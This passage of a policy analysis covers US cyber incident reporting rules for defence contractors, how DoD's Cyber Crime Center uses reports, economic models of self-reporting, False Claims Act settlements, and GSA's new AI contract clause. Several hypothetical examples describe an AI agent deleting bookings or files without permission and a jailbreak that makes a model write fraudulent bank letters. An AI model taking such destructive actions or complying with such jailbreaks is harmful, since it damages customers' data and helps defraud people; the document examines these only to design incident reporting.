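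Starks reported in October 2026 that lawyers expected the final CUI rule between the end of the year and the end of President Trump's term. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the longer deadline but objected that companies would still have to report to separate agency contacts.

The third rule would implement the 2022 act on critical infrastructure, usually called CIRCIA. Congress set the deadlines in the act, so CISA cannot change them. They are 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. Fox Rothschild's *CIRCIA Is Coming* (2026) explains that CISA moved its target for the rule from October 2025 to May 2026 to hold public meetings, then had to postpone them when funding for its parent department lapsed. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. Wiley Rein wrote that week, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*,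 that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks, but Mascellino found this one still pending on 10 November. The draft is not public.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense clause | Discovery of a known or potential incident | 72 hours | In force |
| Contractor incident reporting (FAR Case 2021-017) | Discovery of an incident | 8 hours | Final rule due in September, apparently unpublished |
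| CUI rule, as revised in June 2026 | Discovery of an incident, with suspected incidents excluded | 72 hours | Proposed |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Sent to the White House in October, last seen pending in November |

When the clock starts can matter much more than how many hours a company gets, though the number of hours has drawn most of the complaints. Moving from eight hours to 72 gives a company 64 more hours. In the parts maker example, counting from the internal review instead of the first strange login gave the company three more weeks. Removing suspected incidents from the CUI rule may therefore delay reports more than the longer deadline does. A company with only a suspicion would not have to report yet, and could argue that it discovers an incident only once its investigation confirms one. The defense clause leaves less room for that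 argument because it covers cases where a compromise may have occurred. CIRCIA's "reasonable belief" standard falls somewhere in between, and its effect will depend largely on how CISA explains it.

A narrower trigger also has advantages. If companies report every suspicion within eight hours, many reports will be false alarms. The 2023 proposal raised this risk by asking the public how many reports would involve no actual harm if companies had to report "imminent jeopardy" as well as actual jeopardy.

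They also acknowledged that inconsistent deadlines might lead companies to focus on compliance at the expense of security. The Department of Homeland Security's contracts already require a report within eight hours if an incident could affect sensitive data, or within one hour if personal data is involved. A company that also works for DoD has 72 hours to report the same intrusion to DoD. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) notes that most states have their own laws on breaches of personal data, often with deadlines of 30 to 60 days. Healey's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) cites a government count of 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form.

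Healey thinks attempts to align these rules will fail until governments work out which decisions each report should inform, because those decisions determine how soon a report must arrive and what it must contain. This partly explains the dispute over deadlines. The 2023 proposal is meant to stop an attack from spreading through government networks, so an incomplete report after eight hours is useful. The Cyber Crime Center mostly wants to find out what attackers did and took, and it can wait for that information, so a single deadline for a single report will suit one of these purposes badly.

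### An early or a full report on an AI failure

An overseer of AI models needs both quick warnings and complete reports. If a user finds a jailbreak that makes a model write fraudulent bank letters, it will probably work for other users of the same model, and it can spread among them within hours. An agent that deletes one team's booking may also be deleting bookings at other agencies. A quick warning lets the overseer alert other customers or restrict what the model may do, even if nobody yet knows the cause. But the overseer also has to judge the harm and the repair, which requires information the vendor may not have for weeks.

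A first report on an AI failure could also contain more than a first report on an intrusion. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened in an intrusion because the intruder hides, but a vendor that runs the model and keeps logs can look up the user's request, the model's answer, any actions it took, the model version and the account. On the day someone complains about the deleted booking, the vendor could send the overseer the whole exchange. It could not yet explain why the model deleted the booking or say how many others had disappeared. For the bank letter, the vendor could provide the text and the account immediately, but might never learn who lost money. If the customer runs the model on its own machines, the vendor's first report may contain little more than the complaint.

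This favours an early first report, limited to what the vendor can look up, because a late report cannot serve as a warning and the vendor can add missing details later. DoD's record suggests that contracts need to require a follow-up report by a set date, since contractors who were merely expected to send updates did so for about one incident in nine. Without a follow-up, an overseer would collect many transcripts but learn little about causes, harm or repairs.

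An early deadline also makes it more important how the contract defines discovery, which is harder to settle with AI. A vendor's automatic filter may flag a conversation within seconds, but days may pass before an employee reads it, if anyone does. If the deadline runs from the filter's flag, the vendor will have to report large numbers of false alarms, and the overseer will need staff to sort through them. If it runs from when an employee confirms the problem, a vendor can meet every deadline despite a long backlog of unread flags.

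## What the government did with the reports

Contractors send their reports to a single unit of the Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which also runs DoD's voluntary information-sharing programme. A May 2019 memorandum from the Deputy Secretary of Defense sets out much of what the unit must do with the reports. DoD issued the memorandum to fix weaknesses in how it told the right officials about contractors' incidents.

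### After a report arrives

The center puts a copy of each report on DoD's secret-level network within two hours, according to DC3's *DoD–Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)*, a brochure for contractors. The center also emails several offices, including the one that manages damage assessments, and must send a copy to the contracting officer for each contract the company lists as possibly affected. If the company names neither a contract nor a government contact, the center first has to find out whom to tell.

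Analysts then ask the company for missing details, help it submit malware and request the findings of any forensic firm it has hired. They also check whether another agency is already investigating, so the company does not have to answer the same questions twice. However, a company that gives copies of its disks to the FBI has still not met its duty to DoD.

If an incident is serious, the center must also notify designated leaders within three business days. The criteria GAO lists include a significant loss of sensitive unclassified data from a contractor, a significant loss of service members' personal data, and a new attack technique. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must hear about any incident that DoD has to report to Congress. Officials will struggle to apply these criteria to the many reports that omit whether the attack succeeded.

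The center must also compile an annual report on all known thefts of data. GAO found that the center exceeded this requirement by covering every mandatory and voluntary report it received, and that it posted the result on the classified network and on an unclassified site.

GAO found no fault with how the center handled the reports it received. The center notified leaders when the criteria required it and gave copies of the reports to the agency responsible for counterintelligence at contractors. DoD did worse with incidents on its own networks. For an estimated 47% of those, the network defence teams had no evidence that they had notified the right leaders.

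It is less clear what leaders did with the information. Terry Kalka, who directs the center's contractor unit, said in an interview for *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) that leaders may need to change a mission or the way they buy a system if attackers have taken sensitive information. Kalka said they also need to know if ransomware has stopped a munitions supplier from delivering. The article gives no example of leaders changing a plan because of a report.

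### Counting warnings and counting prevented attacks

The center turns reports into warnings for other companies. Many contain indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address the attackers used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Other companies can search their own systems for these indicators or block them. Some warnings are emails to one company about suspicious activity that concerns it, while others are analyses of which technologies state-backed hackers are after.

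The table compares the output in DC3's *2024 Annual Report* and DC3's *2025 Annual Report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat reports and warnings | 1,549 | 1,296 |
| Indicators | 64,399 | 170,503 |

The number of warnings fell by 16%, while the number of indicators rose to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Neither change shows whether contractors became safer, because a single bulletin can contain anywhere from ten addresses to ten thousand. The figures also don't show how much the reporting clause contributed. Kalka's *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a 2026 slide presentation, lists voluntary reports, government intelligence, network sensors and public research as sources alongside the mandatory reports. Kalka also says that 95% of the center's threat data is not commercially available. If so, contractors get information they could not easily buy, but it may not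 have come from other contractors.

The best example of a timely warning is from January 2024, when the center alerted contractors to attacks by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. The alert went out one day before the vulnerability involved was published more widely. The 2024 report does not say whether a contractor's report prompted the alert, or whether anyone who received it stopped an attack.

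The center also runs a free service that scores and blocks suspicious traffic at more than 350 company firewalls. It blocks about 46,000 threats a month, or roughly four a day at each firewall. The scores draw on more than 60 sources, including the center's own indicators, so a report from one contractor can lead to an automatic block at another. The number of blocks is the closest published figure to a measure of prevention, but it does not show how many blocks depended on a contractor's report or how many of the blocked connections would have done harm.

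The claimed savings have even less to do with incident reports, because they come from another programme, in which friendly hackers look for flaws in contractors' public systems. Kalka's slides put the savings at about $1.3 billion for 2025, which is 128 repaired flaws multiplied by $10.22 million, IBM's figure for the average cost of a data breach. This assumes that every flaw would have led to a separate breach of average cost. The 2024 report credits the same programme with saving contractors about $475 billion. That is more than half of DoD's annual budget, so "billion" is probably a mistake for "million".

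Reports can also give investigators leads, and the center's brochure says they can help with sanctions and arrests. The 2024 report says the center's analysts supplied key evidence for extraditing a Russian national over the Phobos ransomware, but it does not connect that evidence to a contractor's report. Neither annual report gives the number of damage assessments DoD made from the evidence that contractors preserved.

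The center could learn more about the value of its warnings by asking the companies that receive them, because the number of bulletins sent is weak evidence of whether they help. If 40 companies found a listed address in their logs and 30 of them had not noticed it before, that would be fair evidence that the warning helped.

### The network teams' missing records

The center did not receive the records of the teams that monitor contractors' connections to DoD networks, so it could not follow up incidents that appeared only in those records. DoD treats these connections as federal networks, so the teams recorded incidents on them in the database for DoD's own systems. Neither the center nor the counterintelligence agency was part of that process.

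The center's officials told GAO that the records might help them, but that they could not be sure without knowing what the records contained. For example, if a network team sees malicious traffic coming from a company that makes aircraft parts and the center does not know about it, the center cannot call the company, look for the same attack elsewhere or check whether the company has filed a report. DoD had not decided whether the two sides should share this information.

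Access to the database would have solved only part of the problem. Of the incidents recorded there from 2015 through 2021, 91% had no discovery date and 68% did not show how the attacker got in. Missing dates make it hard to tell whether a network team and a contractor have recorded the same incident. Two teams that together entered 69% of the incidents told GAO that they entered an incident only after it was over, which would be too late for a warning.

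GAO recommended that DoD examine whether the center needed these records and decide who should receive them. It has since marked this recommendation, the fourth of six, as implemented. On its page about the audit, GAO says the offices involved began discussing two-way sharing in 2023. A representative of the center now gives twice-weekly briefings on contractors' reports to several agencies, including Cyber Command, which directs the defence of DoD's networks. Since July 2024, the center has also notified Cyber Command's duty officers about high-profile incidents.

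In both examples, the center sends information to Cyber Command, whereas GAO had found a blockage in the other direction. The network teams' records may now reach the center too, but GAO gives no example of this.

GAO closed its fifth recommendation, which called for more complete and timely reports, partly because DoD's free security services reduce the number of incidents and therefore the burden of reporting them. Those services improve security, but they don't improve the quality of the reports that companies still have to file. In January 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation to align the database with DoD's reporting rules as partly addressed, although DoD had expected to finish by June 2025.

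### Who may see a report

A report can reveal weaknesses in a company's security, details of its products and the name of its customer. DoD therefore shares information that identifies the company only with investigators and others who need it for their work. The center's warnings to other companies never name the company that reported the incident.

DoD also has to protect contractors from each other, because it hires private companies to help run the center. Host reports that a subsidiary of Peraton, itself a defence contractor, won the center's main support contract in 2022, worth up to $563 million. Employees of such a company could read about a competitor's breach. Clause 252.204-7009 in support contractors' contracts restricts how they may use or disclose what others have reported. Companies that join the voluntary programme must likewise agree to use its data only for defence and to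 keep it within the programme.

Kalka told Host that anonymity has built trust with member companies. This is plausible, and in the Transportation Command inquiry a few members of the voluntary programme reported far more than the command received under its own clause. But in November 2024, the Department of Defense estimated that only 111 companies a year would send voluntary reports, under a tenth of the roughly 1,300 members. Companies are also not anonymous to the contracting officer, who manages their contract and receives a copy of each mandatory report.

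This arrangement disadvantages people outside the system. A bank that buys software from a defence contractor cannot find out from DoD that the contractor had a breach last year. Researchers cannot check whether the center's summaries match the underlying reports.

Some of this secrecy is not needed to protect companies. Without identifying anyone, DoD could publish the yearly number of mandatory reports, the share that arrived late and the share with unknown outcomes. GAO published these figures for 2015 to 2021 without exposing any company. The center's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 leave out even the number of mandatory reports. More detailed figures carry a risk, since a count of incidents for one type of missile might reveal its only supplier.

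### Three uses for the same report

An overseer can use incident reports to respond to an incident, warn others or estimate how often such incidents happen, and each use needs different information.

| Use | What it needs most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to one incident | The company, the contract, the data affected and preserved evidence | Reports of other incidents |
| Warning others | Technical details of the attack, quickly | The company's name and the full extent of the damage |
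| Estimating frequency | A known share of all incidents, consistent definitions and the number of companies at risk | Speed |

DoD's system seems best suited to responding. The right offices can see a report within hours of its arrival, and DoD has a contractual right to the evidence behind it. The weak point is the companies' reporting. DoD's quick handling cannot make up for a report that comes three weeks late or omits the programme involved.

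Missing reports affect warnings less, because one company's prompt and detailed report can let the center warn all the others. But the center sends most of its warnings to members of the voluntary programme. If the clause covers 80,000 companies, the figure given in the public comment on DoD's estimates, fewer than 2% of them are members. The others have to rely on public notices, such as the advisory on the Akira ransomware that the FBI, CISA, DC3 and HHS (2025) updated in November 2025. The center's warnings have probably prevented some attacks, but the published figures cannot show how many.

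An overseer of AI models would find it harder than the center does to issue warnings, because a warning that included the exact wording of a jailbreak could leak and help others misuse the model. The center can send an attacker's internet address to 1,300 companies with little risk, because the address is of no use to other attackers.

The record is weakest for estimating how often incidents happen. DC3's *Cyber Threat Products* offers quarterly reports based on incidents at contractors. Smithers' *Third Quarter 2025 DCISE Findings*, an assessment company's summary of one of these reports, says that 5% of mandatory reports involved ransomware and that ransomware reports had risen by 56% in a quarter. It gives no totals, so the rise could have been from 9 reports to 14, which could easily be chance, or from 900 to 1,400.

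In March 2026, Kalka said that attacks were becoming more numerous and sophisticated, "pretty much commensurate with what you see in the public", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD Cyber Crime Center official warns industry about AI-boosted cyberattack ‘kill chain’* (2026). The center may have better figures in its classified summaries, but those would still omit incidents that contractors did not report. The network teams' records matter most because they could provide the second list of incidents needed to estimate the total.

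Officials can easily read too much into a count of incidents. DoD recorded 3,880 incidents on its own networks in 2015 and 948 in 2021. Officials credited better defences, but the count would also have fallen if DoD had detected or recorded a smaller share of incidents. An agency that received 14 reports of AI assistants deleting bookings could not tell from that count how many deletions had gone undetected or unreported. It would also need to know how many bookings the assistants had handled.

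## Why a company reports an incident or stays silent

A contractor that finds an intrusion and knows the reporting clause covers it still has to decide whether to report it. Suppose a parts maker discovers that somebody has copied its drawings. If it reports the theft, it will have to pay for lawyers and forensic work, and its customer may trust it less. It avoids both by keeping quiet, unless somebody finds out. Economists' models of this kind of choice suggest why a duty to report may bring in few reports.

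### Lower penalties for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed schemes that punish people less if they report themselves. In their model, people choose whether to do something harmful, such as releasing a pollutant. An authority inspects some of them at random and fines those it catches. Anyone who confesses first pays a smaller fine and avoids inspection. People who care only about their average cost will confess if:

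**fine for confessing ≤ chance of inspection × full fine**

If the full fine is $10 million and the chance of inspection is 20%, a company will report an incident when doing so costs $2 million or less.

A fine of exactly $2 million for confessing leaves the average cost of polluting unchanged, so the leniency does not encourage pollution. But the authority no longer has to inspect those who confess, and it may hear about a spill early enough to limit the damage. The argument also works when the harm is accidental and a company can only make it less likely, which is closer to the situation of a company that suffers an intrusion.

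Inspectors' mistakes weaken the incentive to confess. If inspectors overlook a quarter of violations, the chance of punishment falls from 20% to 15%, so the authority has to cut the fine for confessing to $1.5 million to preserve that incentive.

Everyone in the model confesses if the authority sets the fines correctly, but many real offenders stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for confessing is often too small, and that some people underestimate the penalty or do not realise they have broken a rule. Others know they are unlikely to be caught. Some of the Transportation Command's contractors misread their clause, and a lower penalty would not have led them to report. It might persuade a company that knows its intruder left few traces. By the same reasoning, the discount should be largest when the authority has little evidence of its own.

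Kaplow and Shavell note that their argument applies to private contracts too. An employer, for instance, may be more lenient with workers who admit to stealing than with those it catches. But a customer that wants incident reports controls only part of what reporting costs. Even if DoD promised never to penalise a contractor for an incident it reports, the contractor would still have to pay its lawyers and might lose other customers who heard about the breach.

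### Audits that cannot show what a company knew

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models laws that require companies to report breaches to an authority. In the model, two identical companies decide how much to spend on security, and a breach at one can spread to the other. Each company detects 80% of its breaches, an optimistic figure based on a test of intrusion detection systems. A company that reports a breach bears a disclosure cost, such as paperwork or damage to its reputation. The authority uses the report to advise other companies, which makes breaches less likely to spread. The reporting company gains nothing from this advice, so it has no reason to report unless staying silent is risky.

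The authority therefore audits a random share of the companies that have not reported a breach, and fines them if it finds one. Laube and Böhme assume that an audit finds every breach. They also assume that detection systems give no false alarms and that nobody reports an invented incident. Under these assumptions, companies report the breaches they detect if:

**chance of an audit ≥ disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + fine)**

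In Laube and Böhme's model, the authority has to audit half of the companies when the fine equals the disclosure cost. They calculate that a German law covering all firms with more than 50 employees, of which there were about 80,000 in 2012, would need more than 40,000 audits in each period. Without audits, no fine would have any effect in the model, because the authority would never discover a breach to punish.

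An audit can show that a breach happened, but not whether the company hid it or missed it. In the model, the authority fines both kinds of company. If there are enough audits to make companies report every breach they detect, the only unreported breaches left are the ones they missed, so every fine falls on a company that hid nothing.

Such fines still give companies a reason to look harder for intrusions, but companies may look too hard. Using a companion model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) finds that companies with a duty to report spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

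An auditor might find an email from an engineer warning a manager about a strange login, which would show that the company knew something. But if an overseer punishes only companies that knew, managers have a reason not to investigate strange logins, and engineers have a reason not to email about them. The defense clause has this weakness because its reporting deadline is counted from when the company discovers an incident.

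Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting makes most sense when disclosure costs little, breaches spread easily and companies detect most of them. The authority receiving the reports also has to turn them into advice that works, but Laube and Böhme found no empirical evidence on how well authorities do this. DoD's published counts of warnings and indicators do not provide that evidence either.

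### A simple condition for reporting

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company L. If the company stays silent and somebody exposes the incident, it pays L anyway, plus an extra penalty F for having hidden it. The chance of exposure is p. Reporting is then at least as cheap as silence, on average, when:

**p(L + F) ≥ L**

This restates Laube and Böhme's audit condition, except that p can include exposure by an employee, a journalist or the FBI as well as by an auditor. The table shows the penalty needed when reporting costs $2 million.

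| Chance of exposure (p) | Penalty needed (F) |
|---|---|
| 5% | $38 million |
| 10% | $18 million |
| 20% | $8 million |
| 50% | $2 million |
| 80% | $0.5 million |

If the chance of exposure rises from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed falls from $18 million to $2 million. An overseer that finds hidden incidents more often can therefore do without very large penalties. Such penalties are hard to use because a small subcontractor may not have $18 million, and officials may hesitate to bankrupt a company that makes parts they need.

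Large, rare penalties are also harsher on companies that missed a breach. With a 10% chance of exposure, one such company in ten loses $20 million, while with a 50% chance, half of them lose $4 million each. The average loss is $2 million per company in both cases.

An overseer can also make reporting cheaper. If L falls to $1 million, all the penalties in the table halve.

The condition leaves out other reasons for reporting or staying silent. Many companies report because their contracts require it, regardless of the chance of being found out. A manager who decides to stay silent may have left by the time anyone finds out, leaving the company to face the consequences.

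### What contractors risk under the defense clause

Under DoD's policy, a report is not by itself evidence of poor security, but contracting officers must still consider the incident in an overall assessment. According to a 2023 legal analysis on JD Supra, that assessment can lead to a poor rating in the government's database of past performance or, at worst, a lawsuit based on the incident, alleging that the contractor lied about its security to win the contract.

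The policy restricts what officials may infer from a report, but not what they may infer from the evidence that follows. After a report, DoD can ask for copies of the affected disks, which may show that the contractor never installed safeguards it had promised. Contractors with poor security therefore have much more to fear from reporting than those with good security and up-to-date records, so the policy gives the least protection to the companies whose incidents DoD probably most needs to hear about.

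The risk of staying silent is harder to judge. The clause sets no fine for a missing report. As GAO noted, enforcement is up to each contracting officer, not the Cyber Crime Center, and the officer learns about incidents mainly from copies of submitted reports. The officer also needs the contractor to deliver, and so may be reluctant to start a dispute over a late report.

Inspections of contractors' security could raise the chance that an unreported incident is exposed. In November 2025 DoD began phasing in a certification programme under which outside assessors check some contractors' safeguards. Morgan Lewis reported in September 2026 that certifications at the programme's second level were on pause. Even when they resume, assessors may not find hidden incidents. According to JD Supra's analysis, draft guidance for the programme had assessors test a company's procedures for handling and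 reporting incidents, which is different from searching its network for an old intrusion.

### False Claims Act cases

The False Claims Act poses the strongest threat. A company can break this law by billing under a contract while knowing it has not met the contract's security terms. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

In October 2021, the Justice Department began a campaign to use the False Claims Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity. Its stated targets included companies that knowingly break a duty to monitor and report incidents, according to the law firm Troutman. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, said that companies had chosen silence for too long in the mistaken belief that it was "less risky to hide a breach than to bring it forward".

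The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) counted 16 settlements by the end of 2025, worth over $80 million in total. The main ones since 2024 include:

- In June 2024, Guidehouse paid $7.6 million and Nan McKay and Associates paid $3.7 million over the security of online applications for housing aid, according to Robinson & Cole's *Legal Update*.
- In October 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million over unmet security requirements in more than a dozen military and space contracts, as Wiley Rein describes in *DOJ Continues Crackdown on Cybersecurity Compliance with $1.25M FCA Settlement* (2024).
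- In May 2025, Raytheon and the company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million. Mayer Brown (2026) says that the allegations concerned inadequate security under the defense clause and a similar federal term.
- In July 2025, the genetic testing company Illumina settled for $9.8 million. The government alleged that it had neither disclosed nor fixed a severe vulnerability in its software.
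- Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025. Today's General Counsel's *DOJ Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Risks for Government Contractors* lists the allegations as a missing security plan, poor use of anti-malware tools and an inaccurate security score.
- In June 2026, the logistics contractor LOGZONE paid $507,144 over unmet security requirements in Navy contracts, according to the law firm Sidley (2026).
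- In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over missing security controls on one network, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026).
- In November 2026, ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million. As Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, reports, they had allegedly stored sensitive data in a cloud service without proper safeguards and failed to keep required security plans.

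None of these cases was based on a failure to report an incident. Illumina's comes closest, but it concerned a weakness an attacker could have used, and the government said the company's claims were false whether or not any breach had occurred. ASRC Federal Data Solutions did have a breach, but it paid $306,722 because it had stored Medicare patients' data without securing it, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Contractor Settles False Claims Act Liability for Failing to Secure Medicare*.

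Contractors may rarely hide incidents they know about. Cases against those that do may also be harder to bring. The government can easily show that a security plan is missing, but to punish a company for hiding an incident, it has to discover the incident and show what the company knew.

These settlements may even give a contractor with poor security a reason to stay silent, because they make it riskier to draw attention to missing safeguards and do not show that hiding an incident brings an extra penalty. Verizon found and disclosed weaknesses in a system it had built for the government, and still paid a settlement in 2023. Justice Department policy allows credit for companies that come forward, but a contractor cannot know in advance how much credit it will get.

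The act's rewards for whistleblowers, however, give companies a reason to report. ILC's former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million and a former Honeywell employee will receive $375,823, each about 18% of the settlement in that person's case. The chief information officer of one of Penn State's laboratories brought the case against the university, and a senior member of Georgia Tech's security team brought the case there. People in these jobs would also know about a hidden intrusion, so a manager who wants to conceal one has to consider that a colleague could earn a reward for revealing it.

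The pending government-wide reporting rule could make such lawsuits easier. Bidders would have to vouch for their past reports, so a company that had hidden an incident would have to make a false statement to win its next contract.

The size of the settlements also matters to a company deciding whether to report. Settlements have ranged from $294,000 to nearly $15 million, often a small fraction of the value of the contracts. The whistleblower in the Raytheon case alleged that the company had received over $30 billion. If reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million, and hiding it risked a penalty as large as ILC's, reporting would be cheaper once the chance of exposure reached 13%. With a penalty the size of Georgia Tech's, the chance would have to reach 70%.

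### Insurance, where reporting brings a payment

A cyber insurance policy also requires reporting, but the company that suffers the incident is the customer. It must notify the insurer, often promptly, to have its costs covered. If ransomware shuts down a factory and the policy covers $3 million of the losses, the owner gains far more by reporting than it loses. L in the condition above is then negative, so the company will report even if nobody else could ever find out.

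Insurance gives a company a reason to report an incident only if the loss is worth claiming. Policies make the customer cover the first part of each loss. If that part is $50,000, a company that loses $30,000 gains nothing from a claim and may worry that its premium will rise. An insurer may also refuse to pay a customer that misdescribed its security when it applied for cover, so such a customer may not report the incident.

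Insurers' claims data have an advantage over DoD's reports because an insurer knows how many companies it covers. If 150 of its 10,000 policyholders make a claim in a year, the insurer knows that 1.5% had an incident costly enough to claim for, and how much each claim cost. It can compare these rates across years and industries. The data do not represent all companies, since insurers turn away some applicants and many businesses never apply.

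Claims data also mainly show incidents that quickly cost the victim money. Ransomware and fraudulent payments account for much of what cyber insurers pay out. A spy who copies drawings without disrupting any systems may cause no loss that the policy covers, although DoD wants to know about such intrusions. Claims about AI failures would probably have the same gap. A business might file a claim if an agent wiped its customer database, but it is unlikely to file one over a single deleted room booking. People who lose money to a fraudulent bank letter are not insured under the AI vendor's policy, so their losses would appear in the insurer's data only if they sued the vendor.

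### What a report could cost an AI vendor

An intrusion at a parts maker usually affects only that company and its customers' drawings. An AI vendor may serve the same model to thousands of customers, so a jailbreak that works at one agency will probably work at other agencies, banks and hospitals. If the vendor reports the jailbreak to one customer, it is in effect admitting a flaw in the whole product. It therefore has to weigh its duty under a single contract against the possible loss of all its sales.

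The report may also reach people other than its intended recipient. A competitor could use it in a sales pitch or learn from it how the vendor's safeguards work. People who say the model harmed them could try to obtain it for a lawsuit, as proof of what the vendor knew and when. Investors may also respond by selling shares. In the study by Amir and colleagues, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% after companies disclosed cyber-attacks. A vendor worth $100 billion would lose $720 million in value from a fall of that size. If a confidential report had a 10% chance of leaking, the expected loss from sending it would be $72 million, more than five times what ILC paid. These figures are only illustrative, since investors may care much less about one jailbreak than about a data breach.

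Contract terms can discourage a vendor from reporting an incident. A customer's right to suspend the model gives the vendor more to lose by reporting, and a cap on the vendor's liability limits the penalty for staying silent.

A vendor may also have good reasons to report an incident. Its customers will want to know how to protect themselves, and a vendor that warns them before they discover the problem may keep their trust. If the vendor has already fixed the fault, it can say so in the report.

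The chance of exposure differs greatly between types of failure. When an agent deletes bookings, the people who lost their rooms will complain, and customers may tell each other about the failure. Outside researchers can often reproduce a jailbreak. But only the vendor may be able to connect a fraudulent bank letter to the account that produced it. Suppose that reporting either failure costs $2 million, and that a vendor caught staying silent bears the same cost plus a penalty. If the chance of exposure is 80% for the deleted bookings and 5% for the letter, the penalty needed to make the vendor report is $0.5 million for the bookings and $38 million for the letter.

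## What AI vendors must report under current contracts

When US agencies buy chatbots or AI agents under new GSA contracts, the purchase is subject to GSA clause 552.239-7001, which mostly covers the protection of government data. A vendor must tell the government if an intruder copies what officials typed, but it may not have to report that its model gave a false or dangerous answer.

### From the March draft to the October clause

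GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which covered every kind of AI, on 6 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, the draft followed M-25-22, a White House memo that directs agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts. Companies objected strongly, and GSA gave them until 3 April to comment.

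The second draft came out on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It covered only large language models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain that it applied wherever such a model would process government data, and that its terms would flow down to developers and other companies that might have no contract with the government.

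GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a class deviation, which changes the agency's purchasing rules for a whole group of contracts before any formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, turns it into a regulation. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the long-term contracts that many agencies use to buy commercial products.

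| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI of any kind | Large language models that process government data | Large language models, and products in which one is a material feature, if they handle government data |
| Other companies affected | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
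| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
| Contractor's share of decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The October clause applies only when the government buys AI. If a consultancy uses its own chatbot to write a report for an agency and the chatbot invents a reference, the clause normally does not apply, because the agency bought the report and not the chatbot.

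The change to subcontractors also affects who has to report. Suppose a reseller offers an agency an assistant that sends each question to a developer's computers. The developer handles government data, so the reseller has to pass the clause on to it. If the reseller instead downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer handles no government data and doesn't have to report. The reseller still does, but it may know little about why the model failed.

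### Which incidents count

The March draft required the contractor to report "any confirmed or suspected incident" within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor had to fill in CISA's incident form, notify the contracting officer and any other contacts the agency had named, and send all of them daily updates until it had resolved the incident. It also had to keep logs, disk images and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data.

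The 72-hour and 90-day periods match the defense clause. The daily updates are new and would help with the shortage of follow-up reports that GAO found at DoD, but they suit a break-in better than a flaw in a model. A vendor can close a hole in its network and call the incident resolved, whereas it may make a jailbreak work less often without stopping it completely. If it treated the jailbreak as an incident, it might have to send updates for months, which gives it a reason not to classify the jailbreak as an incident.

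The March draft did not define discovery. It also made "the Contractor or Service Provider" responsible for the report, so a reseller and a developer could each assume the other had sent it. If its terms conflicted with the incident procedures of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, FedRAMP's applied.

For the meaning of "incident", the draft referred to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. That law's definition has two parts:

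- An event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system.
- A violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

The first part describes a typical cyber incident. The second is much broader, and the March draft did not limit it to events under the contract. Read literally, it would cover fraud committed anywhere in the world with the vendor's commercial chatbot. GSA probably did not intend this, since a vendor with millions of users would have to file reports constantly.

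The June draft narrowed the reporting duty. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes it as a 72-hour notice of incidents that affect the handling of government data, with daily updates still required. Contractors would still have had to use CISA's form, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Will's account of what GSA changed between June and October does not mention incident reports.

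### A form designed for break-ins

GSA's March draft listed five things that a contractor had to include in its notice, as far as it knew them:

- the nature and scope of the incident
- the data that might be affected
- the immediate steps taken to fix it
- a timeline for resolving it fully
- measures to stop it happening again.

CISA's questions are more detailed but have a similar focus. Under its 2017 notification guidelines, federal agencies report how badly the incident affected their services, what type of information was lost, how hard recovery will be, when somebody first detected the activity, how many systems, records and users it affected, and where on the network it occurred.

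An agency could learn a lot from these answers about a theft of its prompts, but less about an agent that deleted files. The vendor could truthfully write that an agent deleted 212 files, that staff restored them from a backup, and that the vendor has adjusted the agent's settings. The agency would still not know which version of the model was involved, what the user had asked for, what the agent did before it deleted the files, or whether it had permission to delete anything. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the same thing is likely to happen at other agencies.

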